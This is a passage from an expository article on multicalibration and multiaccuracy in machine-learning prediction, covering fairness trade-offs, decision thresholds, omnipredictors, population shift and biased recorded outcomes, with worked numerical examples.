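Accuracy fell faster as the tolerance approached zero. Methods that changed training could reach higher accuracy, but they usually could not make the groups as equal as post-processing did, probably because their optimisation is harder. Xian and Zhao's method usually had the best trade-off among the post-processing methods.

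Only part of the steep drop in accuracy is unavoidable. Some comes from sampling noise, because a tight limit on a finite sample forces the method to fit that sample closely, and some comes from errors in predicting group membership. If the relative error of the group predictions is $\varepsilon$ and the tolerance is $\alpha$, the theoretical upper bound on the extra classification error is $2\varepsilon/(\alpha+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is about 0.10 at a tolerance of 0.2 and 0.33 at a tolerance of 0.05.

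Xian and Zhao prove that if the predictions of group membership are multicalibrated, the classifier can satisfy the fairness condition exactly even though those predictions are often wrong. In their experiments, calibrating the predictions often made the classifier fairer or more accurate, but not on every dataset.

### Squared error and yes-or-no decisions

A correction can lower squared error and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose a group consists of two halves, and a decision-maker says yes whenever the prediction is above 1/2.

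| | True probability | Original prediction | After a shift of −0.10 | After correcting each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Second half | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Squared error against $p^*$ | 0 | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions | 25% | 25% | 35% | 25% |

The group's average prediction is 0.45 and its average true probability is 0.35, so a multiaccuracy patch lowers every prediction by 0.10. Squared error falls by 0.01, matching the formula for a patch. But the first half's predictions drop below the threshold, so the decision-maker now rejects people who have a 60% chance of a positive outcome. In the last column, a multicalibration patch corrects each half separately and removes all the squared error against $p^*$. The resulting decisions are no better than the original ones, which were already the best possible.

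A wrapper can limit the rise in wrong decisions by adding two sets to the group class, the people for whom the original model's decision is yes and those for whom it is no. Suppose the new prediction for part of the first set is $u\le 1/2$, so the decision there changes to no. Calibration on the first set keeps the true rate $r$ in that part within $\alpha$ of $u$. The error rate there changes from $1-r$ to $r$, a rise of $2r-1\le 2\alpha$. The same argument covers changes from no to yes. The cases that the definition of calibration exempts can add at most $\alpha$, so the share of wrong decisions rises by at most $3\alpha$.

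### One predictor for many losses

A threshold of 1/2 is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a false positive has loss $c_0$ and a false negative has loss $c_1$, it makes sense to treat a case with probability $p$ as positive when $p>c_0/(c_0+c_1)$. *Omnipredictors* uses the example of a model that estimates the probability that a person has an infectious disease. The threshold for deciding whether they may take a walk should differ from the one for deciding whether they may work in a nursing home. If missing an infection in the nursing home is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold there is 5%.

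Anyone who knew $p^*$ could make all these decisions from one number. A model trained for one decision usually can't replace $p^*$. Suppose the risk is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two measurements. The best rule is to act when $x_1>x_2$ if the threshold is 1/2, and when $4x_1>x_2$ if it is 1/5. These rules weight the measurements differently, so recalibrating the score behind the first rule does not produce the second.

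An omnipredictor (see the section on multiaccuracy) comes close to replacing $p^*$, because for each loss its user only has to apply a fixed function to its predictions. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) calls this step local, because it depends only on the prediction for the case at hand. Applying the function takes far less work than training a new model for each loss.

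*Omnipredictors* proves that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for convex losses that satisfy mild smoothness conditions. A loss is convex if an average of two actions costs no more than the average of their costs. The idea is easiest to see when multicalibration is exact. Take the level set with prediction $v$ and any rule $c$ in the class, and let $\bar c$ be the rule's average on that set. Multicalibration implies that $c$ is uncorrelated with the outcomes there, so the rule averages $\bar c$ both among people with outcome 1 and among those with outcome 0. For a convex loss $\ell$,

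$$E_v[\ell(y,c(x))]\;\ge\;E_v[\ell(y,\bar c)]\;\ge\;\min_t E_v[\ell(y,t)].$$

The first step replaces each person's action with the average action, which cannot raise a convex loss. The second step replaces that average with the best single action for the level set. Because the outcome rate there is $v$, this best action can be computed from $v$ alone. Doing this on every level set therefore gives a loss no higher than following $c$. As with squared error, the result extends to weighted sums of the rules in the class.

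The guarantee does not cover rules that apply a cut-off to a function in the class. Suppose an old score gives 0, 0.6 and 0.9 to three equally large sets of people, whose true rates are 0.48, 0 and 0.6. The score is uncorrelated with the outcome, so predicting the average rate of 0.36 for everyone is multicalibrated with respect to the score. The best decision based on that prediction is always no, which is wrong for 36% of people, while saying yes only to those who score 0.9 is wrong for about 29%. Adding the set of people who score 0.9 to the group class fixes this.

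Non-convex losses can also break the argument, because averaging the actions may then raise the loss. The guarantee from calibrated multiaccuracy covers them too. Its proof, as *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) explains, compares losses on real outcomes with losses on outcomes simulated from the predictions. On simulated outcomes, the predictor's recommended action is the best possible, so it does at least as well as $c$. Calibration makes the predictor's own loss the same on real and simulated outcomes. For the rule $c$, the difference between its real and simulated losses is

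$$E\big[\,\big(\ell(1,c(x))-\ell(0,c(x))\big)\,(y-p(x))\,\big],$$

which is zero if the predictor is multiaccurate for the function in the first bracket. The group class therefore has to contain these functions as well as the rules themselves. If the rules only answer yes or no, the function is a weighted sum of the rule and a constant, so multiaccuracy on the original rules and the whole population is enough.

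Isotonic regression has a similar but narrower guarantee. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that it does as well as any rising curve applied to the original model's output, for squared error and a broader family of losses. The guarantee does not extend to rules that use other information about a case.

### When the population changes

All of these results assume that the wrapper's holdout data come from the population the model will serve. Suppose 20% of the patients at one hospital are older, and the model's predictions are 0.10 too low for them and 0.025 too high for everyone else. These errors cancel, so the average prediction is right. At a second hospital, 60% of the patients are older, and the same errors make the average prediction 0.05 too low. If the errors for older and younger patients had both been zero, the average would have been right for any mix of ages.

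Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, turned this observation into a general guarantee. Researchers who want the average outcome in a new population usually reweight their labelled cases to resemble it, which requires a new set of weights for every population. The alternative is to correct one predictor and then average its predictions over unlabelled cases from any new population. Let $w(x)$ be how many times as common the record $x$ is in the new population as in the old one. If $p^*(x)$ is the same in both, the average error in the new population is

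$$E_{\text{new}}[\,y-p(x)\,]=E_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,(y-p(x))\,].$$

This is a multiaccuracy condition for the function $w$, which in the example is 3 for older patients and 0.5 for the rest. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that multiaccuracy is enough to guarantee a good estimate when $w$ belongs to the class, and otherwise one nearly as good as the best reweighting function in the class could give. *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends the approach to estimating how much a treatment helps different patients when the population that will receive it is unknown.

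The guarantee weakens in proportion to how much the mix changes. If the tolerance allows a weighted error of 0.01 for each age group at the first hospital, the average at the second could be off by $3\times0.01+0.5\times0.01=0.035$. The weights, here 3 and 0.5, are largest for groups that are rare in the holdout data and common in the new population.

The guarantee can fail entirely if the populations differ in a way that the class does not describe. Suppose half of the older patients at the first hospital have kidney disease, and the model's predictions are 0.2 too low for them and 0.2 too high for the other half. If the class includes only functions of age, the model needs no correction because these errors average to zero. But if the second hospital is a kidney centre where every older patient has the disease, the predictions are 0.2 too low for all of its older patients, who make up 60%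 of the total. Ye and Li's version of the theorem accounts for this with a term proportional to the distance between $w$ and the nearest function in the class.

No choice of class helps if $p^*$ itself changes. For example, when a new treatment halves the death rate, patients with the same records have different risks than before, and detecting this requires new outcomes.

Universal adaptability is a guarantee about averages and does not extend to squared error. In the earlier example of clinic patients, older and younger patients had true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the model predicted 0.3 and 0.5. If the two ages are equally common, raising every prediction by 0.1 cuts the squared error against $p^*$ from 0.02 to 0.01. At a clinic where 90% of the patients are older, the same patch raises the error from 0.004 to 0.01. To keep group averages right after a shift, the class must contain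 the intersections of the groups with the ways the population might change, such as older patients at the clinic.

Ye and Li report that in earlier studies, multicalibrated predictors performed at least as well as reweighting under such shifts, and often better, both overall and for subgroups.

### Biased outcomes and missing features

The most serious objection to these guarantees is that $p^*$ describes the recorded outcomes, which may be unfair. Risk tools such as COMPAS, for example, predict future arrests. Suppose 30% of released people reoffend in each of two equally large districts, but police arrest 80% of reoffenders in one district and 50% in the other. The recorded rates are then 24% and 15%. If a model correctly predicts a 30% chance of reoffending for everyone, a wrapper that learns from arrests will change its predictions to these rates. This lowers the squared error against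 recorded arrests by 0.013 but raises the squared error against the true chance of reoffending from 0 to 0.013.

Equal error rates calculated from arrests would have the same fault. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge a criticism by Kilbertus and co-authors that no condition based only on predictions, outcomes and recorded features can show how the outcomes came about.

Limited data cause a separate problem. If a lender records only whether applicants belong to a certain community, then $p^*$ is the same for all its members, and multicalibration cannot help the reliable borrowers among them until the lender records something that distinguishes them. Even with better records, the lender may have too few outcomes to learn from if few members have received loans.

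Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede these points. Their method addresses discrimination that arises while a model learns from data, and they present it as one tool among several. They also argue that following $p^*$ is sometimes the fair choice. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic risk should not lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates. It should also not base a prediction on ancestry alone. Multicalibration requires it to look for differences in risk within both populations, even if this leads to more false positives among Ashkenazi customers.

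They accept that preferential treatment may be right where past discrimination has lowered a community's incomes. They answer the complaint that equal error rates are inconsistent with $p^*$ by arguing that the departure can be deliberate. In that case, the decision-maker has chosen to accept the loss of accuracy measured against recorded outcomes.
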